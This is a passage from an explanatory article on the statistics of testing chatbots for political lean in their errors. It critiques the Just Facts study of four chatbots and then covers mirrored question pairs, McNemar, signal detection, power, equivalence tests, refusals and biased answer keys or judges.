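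For the other three chatbots, the sign test against a 50:50 split gives p-values of 0.004 for Gemini, 0.02 for Claude and 0.82 for Grok, while Fisher's test gives 0.10, 0.25 and 0.29, respectively. An evaluator would therefore report a significant lean to the left in three of the four chatbots using the sign test, but in one using Fisher's test.

Just Facts reaches the second conclusion. Agresti states that only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant with 95% confidence, and compares the differences to grades on a single test rather than to a student's average for the semester. But in his closing summary he calls ChatGPT "leftwardly misinformed", applies that description in varying degrees to Gemini and Claude, and calls Grok "rightwardly misinformed". The study's significance tests do not support the descriptions of Gemini, Claude and Grok.

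Grok's result also depends on what the evaluator counts. Agresti writes that Grok, unlike the others, gave more falsehoods from the right than from the left. That is true of its error rates, 27% on right traps and 16% on left traps. By count, Grok gave 11 falsehoods from the left and 9 from the right, but the counts depend on how many traps of each kind Just Facts wrote. With twice as many right traps of the same difficulty, Grok would probably have given about 18 falsehoods from the right and still 11 from the left. The rates are a better guide to Grok's lean, but they are imprecise. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 28 points higher on right traps to about 7 points higher on left traps. Grok may well lean right, but the study is too small to tell.

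Agresti's letter grades make some small differences look larger than they are. On the left traps, Gemini gets a C and Claude a B, but their scores differ by only three wrong answers.

### Testing four chatbots at once

Even ChatGPT's p-value of 0.028 is weaker evidence of bias than it would be from a single test, because Just Facts tested four chatbots. One test of an unbiased model has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. Four independent tests of unbiased models have up to a 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and the chance grows as more models are tested.

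The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method protects against false alarms equally well and is less likely to miss a real effect. With four tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 3, the next by 2 and the largest by 1. It then raises any corrected value that is lower than the previous one to equal it. Neither method requires the tests to be independent, which matters here because all the chatbots answered the same questions.

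| Chatbot | Sign test against 50:50 | After Holm's correction | Fisher's exact test | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.11 |
| Gemini | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Claude | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Grok | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Three of the chatbots show a significant lean with the wrong baseline, even after the correction, but none does when the baseline reflects the number of questions.

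Someone who suspected ChatGPT in particular before seeing any data could reasonably use the uncorrected 0.028, but anyone who picked the most striking of four results should use 0.11.

Pooling the four chatbots' answers gives a larger sample but overstates the evidence, because the chatbots are likely to get the same questions wrong. Together they gave wrong answers to 57 of 268 left traps (21%) and 17 of 132 right traps (13%). The p-value for this difference would be about 0.04 if all 400 answers were independent.

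Fisher's test may also overstate it, because the test assumes that errors on different questions are independent. Just Facts gave the chatbots all the questions in a single file, so an early answer could have influenced later ones.

### What the choice of questions can explain

Fisher's test corrects for the number of traps on each side but not for their difficulty. Suppose the left traps were twice as likely as the right traps to cause an error in any model, whatever its politics. The baseline share of errors on left traps would then be (67 × 2) / (67 × 2 + 33), or about 80%. An unbiased model that made 19 errors would make about 15 on left traps, and chance alone would produce 17 or more about a quarter of the time. The choice of questions therefore matters a great deal, because the published results neither show nor rule out that the left traps were harder.

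Just Facts made that choice. AllSides' *Just Facts* rates the organisation's content as Center, with low confidence, and judges that its founders are on the political right. Media Bias Fact Check's *Just Facts* rates it Right-Center with a mixed factual record. Its reviewer praises the organisation's sourcing and neutral wording but finds a lean to the right in which facts it selects, especially on gun control. These ratings do not show that any of the 100 questions is unfair, but they suggest that the choice of questions needs the most scrutiny. A left-leaning institute that wrote its own 100 questions would deserve the same scrutiny, since people tend to know their opponents' favourite falsehoods better than their own side's and may write more demanding questions about them.

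The study has safeguards, but they don't make its questions equally difficult. Just Facts wrote a pre-analysis plan, a record of what it would measure and how, revised it after comments from three academics with PhDs, and finished it before opening any chatbot accounts. This makes it harder to change the scoring after seeing the results. The researchers also used new accounts in a freshly installed browser so that the chatbots could not adapt their answers to information about Just Facts. Four of the five academics whom the organisation later asked to review the study responded, all favourably.

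Agresti notes that many of the questions came from a Just Facts project whose material is online. Claude cited the Just Facts website three times, and Grok cited it too. A chatbot that finds the evaluator's answers will make fewer errors, and if the answers to right traps are easier to find online than the answers to left traps, more of the remaining errors will favour the left. The published results do not include a breakdown that would test this.

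Issues & Insights (2020) describes an earlier Just Facts poll of regular US voters, in which the most commonly believed misinformation also matched left-leaning narratives. One explanation is that these falsehoods are more widespread, so both voters and chatbots absorb them. Another is that Just Facts tends to write harder questions when the tempting wrong answer leans left. Just Facts wrote both sets of questions, so the agreement between voters and chatbots does not favour either explanation.

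Evidence from another organisation's questions is more useful. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on the Forum AI test, which put more than 3,100 questions to the same four chatbots. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok's leaned right. This matches the Just Facts error rates, so the pattern is less likely to come only from one organisation's choice of questions. But a biased answer is not necessarily false, so the test only indirectly supports a lean in the errors.

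Comparing the chatbots with each other avoids some of the difficulty problem, because they all answered the same questions. If the left traps were harder, all four chatbots should have had similar trouble with them. But 9 of Grok's 20 errors were on right traps, compared with 2 of ChatGPT's 19. A Fisher's test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.03. This figure is rough because the test ignores that both chatbots answered the same questions. The pair is also the most striking of six, and a Bonferroni correction for that raises the p-value to about 0.19. A question-by-question comparison of the two chatbots, using the study's spreadsheet, would be more precise. Even a clear difference would show only that Grok's errors lean further right than ChatGPT's, not which of the two is biased.

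## Mirrored questions, acceptance thresholds and sample size

An evaluator can avoid estimating the baseline split by writing the questions in mirrored pairs. The two questions in a pair are alike, except that a wrong answer to one favours the left and a wrong answer to the other favours the right. If the two are equally hard, a model with no lean is as likely to miss only the first as only the second, so the baseline is 50:50 whether the pair is easy or difficult.

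### McNemar's test

Suppose a model answers 200 mirrored pairs, each question once, with these invented results:

| | Right trap correct | Right trap wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Left trap correct** | 150 | 12 |
| **Left trap wrong** | 28 | 10 |

In 160 pairs the model gets both questions right or both wrong, so those pairs give no evidence of direction. McNemar's test sets them aside and treats the other 40 as tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin tossed 40 times has a 0.017 probability of splitting at least as unevenly as the observed 28 to 12, so a model with no directional bias would rarely produce this result. The calculation is the same as in the sign test, but here the design justifies the 50:50 baseline.

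The model misses 38 left traps (19%) and 22 right traps (11%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 14, so the lean could be slight or large.

The figure of 0.017 comes from the exact version of the test, which is more cautious than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version gives a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The test allows a false alarm rate of up to 5%, but the exact version's rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it misses more real differences. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. Its false alarm rate also stayed below 5% in every scenario, and it gives 0.012 for 28 against 12.

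### What makes a pair a true mirror

The questions in a true mirror have the same form and the same options, and their answers are about equally well known. Suppose unemployment rose from 4% to 5% under the left-wing governor of one state and under the right-wing governor of another state of similar size. The question "Did unemployment rise or fall under this governor?" is a left trap for the first state and a right trap for the second, because the wrong answer, "fall", makes the governor look better.

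Swapping the names in a question may not produce a mirror. Suppose the deficit fell under a left-wing president and rose under a right-wing one, and the evaluator asks whether it fell under each. The wrong answer is "no" for the left-wing president, which makes that president look worse, and "yes" for the right-wing president, which makes that one look better. Both errors favour the right, so the pair contains two right traps and no left trap.

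A pair of questions can also fail even when its wrong answers favor opposite political sides, as they should. Suppose crime rose equally under two mayors, and the evaluator asks whether it fell under the left-wing mayor and whether it rose under the right-wing one. The wrong answer is "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. A model with a habit of answering "no" would get only the second question wrong, and the test would count that habit as right-wing bias.

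Models favor one answer word often enough to matter. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either alone or after a run of earlier questions. The earlier answers changed the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, and even a balanced history moved models toward "no". Asking each question in a fresh conversation removes the influence of earlier answers but not a standing preference for one word, so the wrong answer should be the same word in both halves of a mirrored pair.

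Mirrored questions match most closely when they ask about supplied data. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people read a small table of results from a fictional study. The table concerned either a skin cream or a gun control measure, and a hasty reading suggested the wrong conclusion. An evaluator could show a model such a table twice, swapping the labels so that the gun measure reduces crime in one version and increases it in the other, while the arithmetic stays the same. This would test how the model reasons about the figures it is given, but would not detect a directional bias in what it recalls.

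When mirrored questions are imperfectly matched, rewording can help check whether a difference in results reflects bias. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares models' stereotype scores across languages, first rewords the English items without changing their meaning, to measure how much scores change from wording alone. An evaluator could likewise pair each left trap with a reworded version of itself. If splits like 28 to 12 also appear between the two versions, the same split between left and right traps is little evidence of directional bias.

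Some political falsehoods have no counterpart on the other side. An audit that uses only mirrored pairs leaves them out, so it could miss a bias that appears only on those subjects.

### MathComp

Arithmetic problems avoid most of these difficulties because their answers are certain and the evaluator can vary one word at a time. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) introduces MathComp, a set of 300 problems that each compare two people's totals of something such as money or time. The model has to answer whether the second person's total is "more", "less" or "equal".

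Each problem comes in 14 versions, with seven wordings that each appear once at the beginning of the prompt and once at the end. One wording is neutral, three ask directly whether Person A spent more, less or the same, and three give a hint, such as "Person A often spends more". The correct answer is the same in every version, so the versions of a problem can be compared with one another. In May 2025, the team tested a large and a small model from each of three families, GPT, Claude and Qwen.

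The score for errors toward "more" is

(wrong answers of "more") / (problems where "more" is wrong).

The correct answer is "more" in 87 problems, "less" in 119 and "equal" in 94. A model therefore has 213 chances to say "more" wrongly and 181 to say "less" wrongly, and the formula corrects for this difference.

With neutral wording at the start of the prompt, the models already leaned toward "more". When "more" was wrong, they still gave that answer at rates ranging from 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 93% for the smallest Qwen model. Adding the word "more" raised this rate in most models, and adding "less" raised the rate of wrong "less" answers. Wrong "equal" answers were rare under neutral wording but reached 94% in one case when the prompt contained "equal". Letting the models reason freely before answering brought most rates below 30%.

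Sonnet 3.7 is an exception. When the opening hint contained "more", it wrongly answered "more" in 28% of the cases where that error was possible, but when the hint contained "less", it did so in 51%. These figures come from problems that mention no demographic group, although Shafiei and colleagues suggest that the model's assumptions about such groups may override the hint. A simpler explanation is that the hint describes the first person, while the answer describes the second. If Person A often spends less, Person B presumably spends more, so a model that based its answer on the hint's meaning would answer "more", while the other models may simply have copied the word.

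Some of the recorded errors came from how models worded their answers, not from arithmetic. When the team required a structured answer with reasoning, models often solved the problem and then stated the result in the prompt's terms, for example that Person A spends less than Person B. The scoring method recorded this as "less", though the correct label was "more". Even when the correct answers are certain, an evaluator has to read a sample of the errors before interpreting their direction.

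### Sensitivity and acceptance thresholds

In many audits, a model judges claims as true or false. Its errors may favour the left because it is less able to tell true claims from false ones on some subjects, or because it accepts left-favouring claims on less evidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these explanations.

The theory assumes that each claim gives the model some amount of evidence that it is true. True claims give more on average, but the two groups overlap. The model accepts every claim whose evidence exceeds its acceptance threshold. Let H be the share of true claims that the model accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. Then

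d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model accepts claims readily.

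Suppose a model accepts 90% of true left-favouring claims and 30% of false ones. Since z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d′ is 1.81 and c is −0.38. The right-favouring claims work the same way:

| Claims | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-favouring | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Right-favouring | 80% | 18% | 1.76 | 0.04 |

The model distinguishes true from false almost equally well on both sides, but it has a lower threshold for accepting left-favouring claims. With 100 claims of each of the four kinds, it would accept 30 false left-favouring claims and reject 20 true right-favouring ones, making 50 errors that favour the left, compared with 28 that favour the right. This skew doesn't show in the model's accuracy, which is 80% on left-favouring claims and 81% on right-favouring ones. If the model applied the threshold of 0.04 to both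 sides, about 37 errors would favour each side, so the difference in thresholds accounts for the whole skew.

The evidence for equal sensitivity is weaker than the evidence for unequal thresholds. With 100 claims of each kind, the difference of 0.42 in c has a standard error of about 0.15, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference of 0.05 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.30, so the real difference could be half a unit in either direction. The claims also have to be comparable. If the left-favouring claims, both true and false, are better written, the model may accept more of them for reasons unrelated to politics.

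People show a similar pattern. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) had 274 American Democrats and Republicans judge 80 headlines, 20 for each combination of true or false and pro-Democrat or pro-Republican. Their acceptance thresholds averaged 0.66 lower for headlines that suited their own party, a larger gap than the invented model's 0.42. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports that political agreement affected people's willingness to believe politicians' statements about eight times as much as it affected their ability to tell true statements from false ones.

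Prompts can move a language model's threshold without improving its judgement. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tests warnings and examples meant to protect models against misinformation. On a small Llama model, several of them raised the threshold c by about 0.3 but barely changed the model's ability to tell true from false. The model rejected more true statements as well as more false ones. A measured threshold therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and an audit should use the same prompt for both sides.

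*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings of news outlets with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses such outlets. Three models tended to misjudge right-leaning outlets as unreliable and centrist or left-leaning outlets as reliable. A threshold difference might also explain this pattern. Calculating c and d′ separately for each political group of outlets would show whether the models apply different thresholds to the groups or are worse at judging some of them.

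A model accepts more false claims than true ones only if its d′ is negative, meaning that its evidence ranks claims in the wrong order. Changing the threshold cannot produce this pattern. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports such reversals in models judging whether people or AI had written German texts. The models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well, but their answers often ranked them backwards.

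If a model accepts all or none of a group of claims, z is infinite. Hubeny and colleagues therefore replace a share of 0 with 1/(2N) and a share of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims, so with 20 headlines 0% becomes 2.5%. The formulas assume that the evidence for true claims varies as much as the evidence for false ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption over 168,000 trials with three models. In the models trained to follow instructions, the ratio of the two spreads was between 0.52 and 0.63, where 1 would mean they were equal. At a ratio of 0.6, raising the threshold until F falls from 30% to 18% would by itself raise d′ from 1.81 to 1.96. An evaluator can avoid the assumption by collecting confidence ratings and measuring how often the model rates a true claim above a false one.

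### Permutation tests

McNemar's test needs one right or wrong answer to each question. A permutation test also handles repeated answers and partial scores:

1. For each mirrored pair, subtract the share of wrong answers to the right trap from the share of wrong answers to the left trap. A model that misses the left trap in four answers out of five and the right trap in one out of five scores +0.6.
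2. Average these differences over all pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, reverse the sign of its difference if the coin lands heads, and take the average again. This imitates a model with no lean, for which the two labels would be interchangeable.
4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times and count the averages at least as far from zero as the real one.
5. Calculate p = (count + 1) / (10,000 + 1).

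*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses this procedure to compare models' answers to the same questions with and without language mistakes in the prompt. On the invented data, about 166 of the 10,000 averages would be as extreme as the observed average, which gives a p-value of 0.017, the same as the exact McNemar test.

If ten pairs concern the same law, their errors are not independent, so the evaluator should toss one coin for all ten. The evaluator must also record which answers belong together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that paired tests on its 5,000 problems were impossible because the records did not link results across conditions.

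Shuffling the labels of unpaired questions brings back the baseline problem, since it treats a hard left trap and an easy right trap as interchangeable. An outside measure, such as a human's grade, can help. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) tests whether AI graders favour mathematical solutions from OpenAI's models. It subtracts a human's grade from the AI's grade for each solution before shuffling the labels, so that a real difference in quality doesn't look like favouritism.

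### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A regression can estimate the lean while allowing for several other influences on error.

1. Give each answer its own row, recording whether it was wrong, which question and pair it belongs to, and its side, +½ for a left trap or −½ for a right trap.
2. Model the log-odds of an error, that is, the logarithm of the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one, as

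   log-odds = α + β × side + v_pair + w_question.

3. Have the software estimate α, β and the spread of v and w. It treats v and w as random effects, values that vary around zero from one pair or question to the next.
4. Convert β to an odds ratio, e^β. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of an error are twice as high on the left trap as on the right trap of a similar pair.
5. Fit the model again without β and test whether the fit becomes significantly worse.

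The term v covers difficulty that both halves of a pair share, and w covers errors that the model repeats on one question, like u in the three-layer model of error. Without w, the regression would treat repeated answers as independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) likewise recommends one term for each group of questions and another for each question within the group. If the model answers each question only once, the evaluator can't separate w from sampling noise and should leave it out.

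The regression can include other features, such as the number of options or whether the right answer is "yes", and it can cover several models at once. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) uses random effects for both question and model.

A random effect for each question does not correct for an unfair set of questions. It allows difficulty to vary, but only around an average that is the same on both sides. If an evaluator's unpaired left traps are harder on average, the extra errors go into β and look like political lean.

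The calculation also fails if the model makes no errors on one side, because the estimated odds ratio becomes infinite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) handles this kind of problem with a penalty that limits extreme estimates.

### How many errors a test needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a lean of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most experiments with human raters in natural language processing were too small to detect small effects. Audits of directional bias are especially prone to this problem because only the model's errors count toward the sample.

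Suppose a model's errors divide 60:40 where an unbiased model's would divide 50:50. The number of independent errors needed to detect this with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the desired power, and the 0.1 from the difference between 60% and 50%. If a model gets 8% of questions wrong, it takes about 2,400 questions to collect 194 errors.

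| True split | Errors needed | Questions at a 20% error rate | At 8% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 783 | 3,915 | 9,790 | 39,150 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 970 | 2,425 | 9,700 |
| 70:30 | 47 | 235 | 590 | 2,350 |

Better models are therefore harder to test for directional bias. An evaluator can get more errors by writing harder questions, but the model's bias on those questions may differ from its bias on ordinary ones.

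Mirrored pairs need slightly more questions, because pairs with two errors don't count. At an 8% error rate, getting 194 pairs with exactly one error takes at least 1,300 pairs, or 2,600 questions. The number is higher if the model tends to get both halves of the same pair wrong.

Miller's sample-size formula for comparing two models also works for comparing two sides. The number of pairs needed is 7.85 times the variance of the differences within pairs, divided by the square of the difference to be detected. In the invented data, that variance is 0.19, so detecting a gap of 8 points with 80% probability takes about 240 pairs, slightly more than the 200 in the audit.

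Small audits often miss a real lean, even when their questions are balanced. ChatGPT made 19 errors in the Just Facts study, and a sign test on that many errors would detect a true 60:40 lean only about 7% of the time. With 40 errors, the chance is about 20%. The result is then significant only if the split is at least 27 to 13, so any significant result would overstate a 60:40 lean.

These figures assume independent errors. In Temkit's study, 8,387 observations carried about as much information as 870 independent ones, because many concerned the same items. For complicated designs, simulation is safer than a formula. *Lost in Translation* adds a shift of known size to data without one and reruns the analysis 200 times to measure how often it detects the shift.

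### Equivalence tests

A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is balanced. If 21 errors favour the left and 19 the right, the sign test gives p = 0.87, but with only 40 errors, the model could still have a considerable lean.

An equivalence test requires evidence that a model is balanced, instead of assuming balance until there is evidence of a lean. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest lean that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true lean is at least that large. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a lean beyond the margin in each direction, and the evaluator concludes that the model is balanced only if both succeed. In practice, the evaluator checks whether a 90% confidence interval for the lean lies entirely within the margin.

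With a margin from 40% to 60%, four invented audits come out as follows.

| Errors favouring left and right | Sign test | 90% interval for the left's share | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 19 | p = 0.87 | 40–65% | Too few errors to tell |
| 110 and 104 | p = 0.73 | 46–57% | Balanced within the margin |
| 1,080 and 920 | p = 0.0004 | 52–56% | A real lean, but within the margin |
| 28 and 12 | p = 0.017 | 58–82% | A real lean, perhaps beyond the margin |

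If a model's errors truly divide evenly, an evaluator needs about 214 of them for an 80% chance of showing that the split falls within this margin. Narrowing the margin to between 45% and 55% raises the number needed to about 860.

A real lean can also be too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, McNemar's test showed a difference between the languages for four models. None of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, and all four models performed equivalently in both languages under equivalence tests with a margin of 10 points.

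An acceptance margin set as a share of all questions can hide a severe skew in the errors. *TextSeal* (2026) tests whether people notice a hidden watermark in a model's text. In 2,000 English comparisons, raters preferred the watermarked version 124 times and the ordinary one 146 times, and nearly all the rest were ties. The study's margin was 5% of all comparisons, including ties, and the gap of 22 is 1.1% of them. That margin suits a study of whether users will notice a difference. In an audit of direction, correct answers would correspond to ties. Given enough questions, a model that missed 4% of left traps and no right traps would pass with the same margin, even though all its errors favoured the left. An evaluator testing for direction should instead set the margin on how the errors split between left and right.

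The margin also needs a justification independent of the results. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets it at 5 points and repeats the test at 3 and 7. *Relative Bias* (2025) derives it from the variation among other models. That method can show that a model resembles the others, but not that it is balanced, because they may all lean the same way.

### Refusals as missing data

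Refusals can distort the direction of a model's remaining errors, even though a refusal is not a false statement and has no direction itself. Suppose a model would miss 20 of 100 left traps and 20 of 100 right traps if it answered everything, but it refuses 10 of the left traps it would have missed. It then makes 10 errors favouring the left and 20 favouring the right. Its false statements lean right because of which questions it refused, although its underlying knowledge is balanced.

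Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, which *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) defines in the context of translation. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the content, as when a connection fails. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on what the evaluator can observe, such as the topic. They are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing answers themselves. An evaluator can safely leave out refusals in the first case, and in the second after adjusting for what can be observed. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) puts safety refusals in the first group, alongside network delays, which is a doubtful assumption for political questions.

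*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports that a small Llama model refused to write passages supporting some claims about Donald Trump and COVID-19, but readily criticised controversial claims it would not support. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) tested 18 models with questions on 45 political topics. The models refused 2.1% of neutral questions about Joe Biden's policies and 3.9% of those about Trump's. The software that identified refusals was itself biased towards flagging answers about Trump, so the researchers replaced both names with letters before using it.

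A measured refusal rate can depend more on the definition of refusal than on the model's behaviour. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), 20% of one model's replies counted as abstentions under one rule and 1% under another.

Researchers treat refusals in different ways. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes them and then checks whether the results change when each refusal is replaced with the model's most common answer to that item. *JMed48k* (2026), a medical exam, counts them as wrong so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. That makes sense for an exam, but in a test of political bias it would count a refusal as an error the model never made. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 65% of true political headlines. Counting "unsure" as wrong gave an accuracy of 52%, although the model had asserted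 nothing false about most of the true headlines.

To test for direction, an evaluator can score refusals as 0 and compare refusal rates separately, using McNemar's test on pairs where the model refused only one question. Asking again for a best guess may recover some missing answers, though a guess the model gives when pressed is different evidence from a statement it makes unprompted.

A worst-case calculation shows how much the remaining gaps could change a result. Temkit could not classify 7% of replies as "yes" or "no". Filling them in with the answers that most weakened the main result moved it from −0.17 to −0.03, while the answers that most strengthened it moved it to −0.32. In the invented audit, suppose the 160 uninformative pairs included 10 with a refusal. If all 10 would have shown only the right-favouring error, the split becomes 28 to 22 and p rises to 0.48. If all 10 would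 have shown only the left-favouring error, it becomes 38 to 12 and p falls to 0.0003. Even three refusals in place of right-favouring errors would raise p above 0.05.

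## Errors in the labels for truth and slant

A test for direction needs two labels for each answer, one for whether it is false and one for which side it favours. People or software assign these labels, and both make mistakes. If the mistakes lean to one side, they can make a balanced model look biased or hide a real bias, and asking the model more questions won't correct the result.

### Which claims enter the test

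Fact-checking organisations are a convenient source of questions because they have already rated thousands of political claims, but their collections are uneven. *Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) counts the claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact examined during Barack Obama's first term. About 2,200 came from Republicans and 1,200 from Democrats. PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican claims and 56% of the Democratic ones half true or worse.

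A model with no lean would appear to lean right on this collection, because it would have more chances to make errors that favour the right. If every claim favours its speaker's party and the model misjudges one claim in ten, it will make about 205 errors that favour the right and 135 that favour the left. Comparing error rates removes this skew only if fact-checkers pick equally difficult claims from both parties.

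The evidence on how fact-checkers choose what to check is mixed. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. After allowing for prominence and other factors, they found no detectable difference by party, while party leaders received about two extra checks a year. But the study leaves out presidents and doesn't examine which of a politician's statements PolitiFact chose. Louis-Sidois, in *Both Judge and Party?*, found that French fact-checkers checked politicians close to their own outlet's politics less often, and were more likely to pick correct statements when they did. Repeating the analysis with US fact-checkers gave similar results.

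Conservative critics point to PolitiFact's verdicts. Between January and May 2025, PolitiFact rated 58 of 68 Republican claims and 9 of 23 Democratic ones mostly false or worse, according to a count by the media watchdog NewsBusters reported in The Daily Signal (2025). *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations* (Graham, 2025) quotes and disputes PolitiFact's stated policy of checking the party in power more often. That policy could explain why it checked more Republican claims but not the difference in ratings, which could come from biased selection, biased ratings or a real difference in the claims.

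Andreottola and Louis-Sidois show how hard it is to infer motive from such figures. In their mathematical model, politicians make fewer false claims when they expect a check, so an impartial fact-checker finds the same share of falsehoods on both sides. The imbalance at PolitiFact could then come from a strong bias towards Democrats, or from a mild bias against them, because Democrats who expected closer scrutiny would be more careful. Both explanations depend on politicians responding to fact-checks in this way.

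The politician named in a claim is a poor guide to which side the claim favours. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, analysed 35,014 statements checked by PolitiFact and Snopes. False statements were 88% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats and 27% less likely to mention Republicans. But the false statements that named politicians were also more likely to be pro-Republican, presumably because many of them attacked Democrats. An evaluator who scored each claim as favouring whoever it mentioned would often get the direction of the slant wrong.

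### Who writes the answer key

An error in the answer key counts against a model that gets the question right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions correctly, but the key is wrong on ten of them, eight times in the left's favour. The model will appear to make ten errors, eight of which favour the right. A second model that makes only the key's ten mistakes will get a perfect score, although eight of them favour the left. A slanted key therefore makes accurate models seem to lean the other way and hides the slant of models that share it.

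DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and graded the answers against PolitiFact's own verdicts. Most models did poorly from memory, but the best scored 0.90 out of 1 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles. Those summaries stated the verdict. The high scores show that models can find and report a fact-checker's rating, and would be just as high if that rating were wrong.

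Web search causes a similar problem. In about 45% of their replies, two GPT models with search linked to the PolitiFact article that supplied the answer. The sources they cited also leaned left, but their lean was measured by which party's supporters shared each website on Twitter, and a site shared mostly by Democrats can still be accurate.

The labels also depend on the cut-off between true and false. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois counted "half true" as false, while NewsBusters did not. If a model accepts a half-true claim, it makes an error under the first rule but not under the second. When half-true claims come mainly from one party, changing the cut-off changes the direction of the model's errors. An evaluator can recalculate the results with both cut-offs and check whether they hold on claims where fact-checkers with different politics agree.

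### Who judges the answers

When a model answers in its own words, evaluators increasingly use another language model, known as a judge, to decide whether the answer matches the key. Judges can differ greatly in strictness. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four models to rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians, one from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%.

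All four judges, including Grok, still rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Differences in strictness between judges change the percentage of articles labelled biased, but they may not change how each judge ranks two sources. Judges that agree can still share a lean, however. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges that agreed closely gave a deliberately balanced answer an average score of +15.5, on the left side of the scale. They gave a clearly left-leaning answer +50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. With only one balanced answer, it's hard to tell whether its score reflects a lean in the judges or in the answer itself.

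A judge's prompt can make its errors one-sided. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested judges with worked examples in their prompts. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than human raters did. An equal skew toward rejection had no comparable effect. An evaluator who used different examples for left-wing and right-wing topics could create a political skew this way. The choice of judge also affects the direction of error. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that each model tended to rate either too high or too low on two different tasks.

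A model trained to favor true statements can still have a political slant. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, which score answers during post-training. Those trained on data about truthfulness scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of 12 cases, even though the researchers had removed the explicitly political content they found in the data.

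Human judges have political leanings too. Hubeny and colleagues' volunteers needed less evidence to accept headlines that suited their party. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an Austrian experiment that attached party names to political statements at random. Trained coders rated statements more positively when they were attributed to the Greens and more negatively when they were attributed to the far-right Freedom Party.

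*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, shows how to check for such effects. The study had a second model repeat the judging, hid the countries' names in some of the answers, and asked two people to rate 50 pairs of answers without seeing the judges' scores. The main conclusions held. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), judges from China, the EU and the US agreed least about Russia and Ukraine, so an evaluator should report agreement by topic as well as overall.

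### The Directional Hallucinations study

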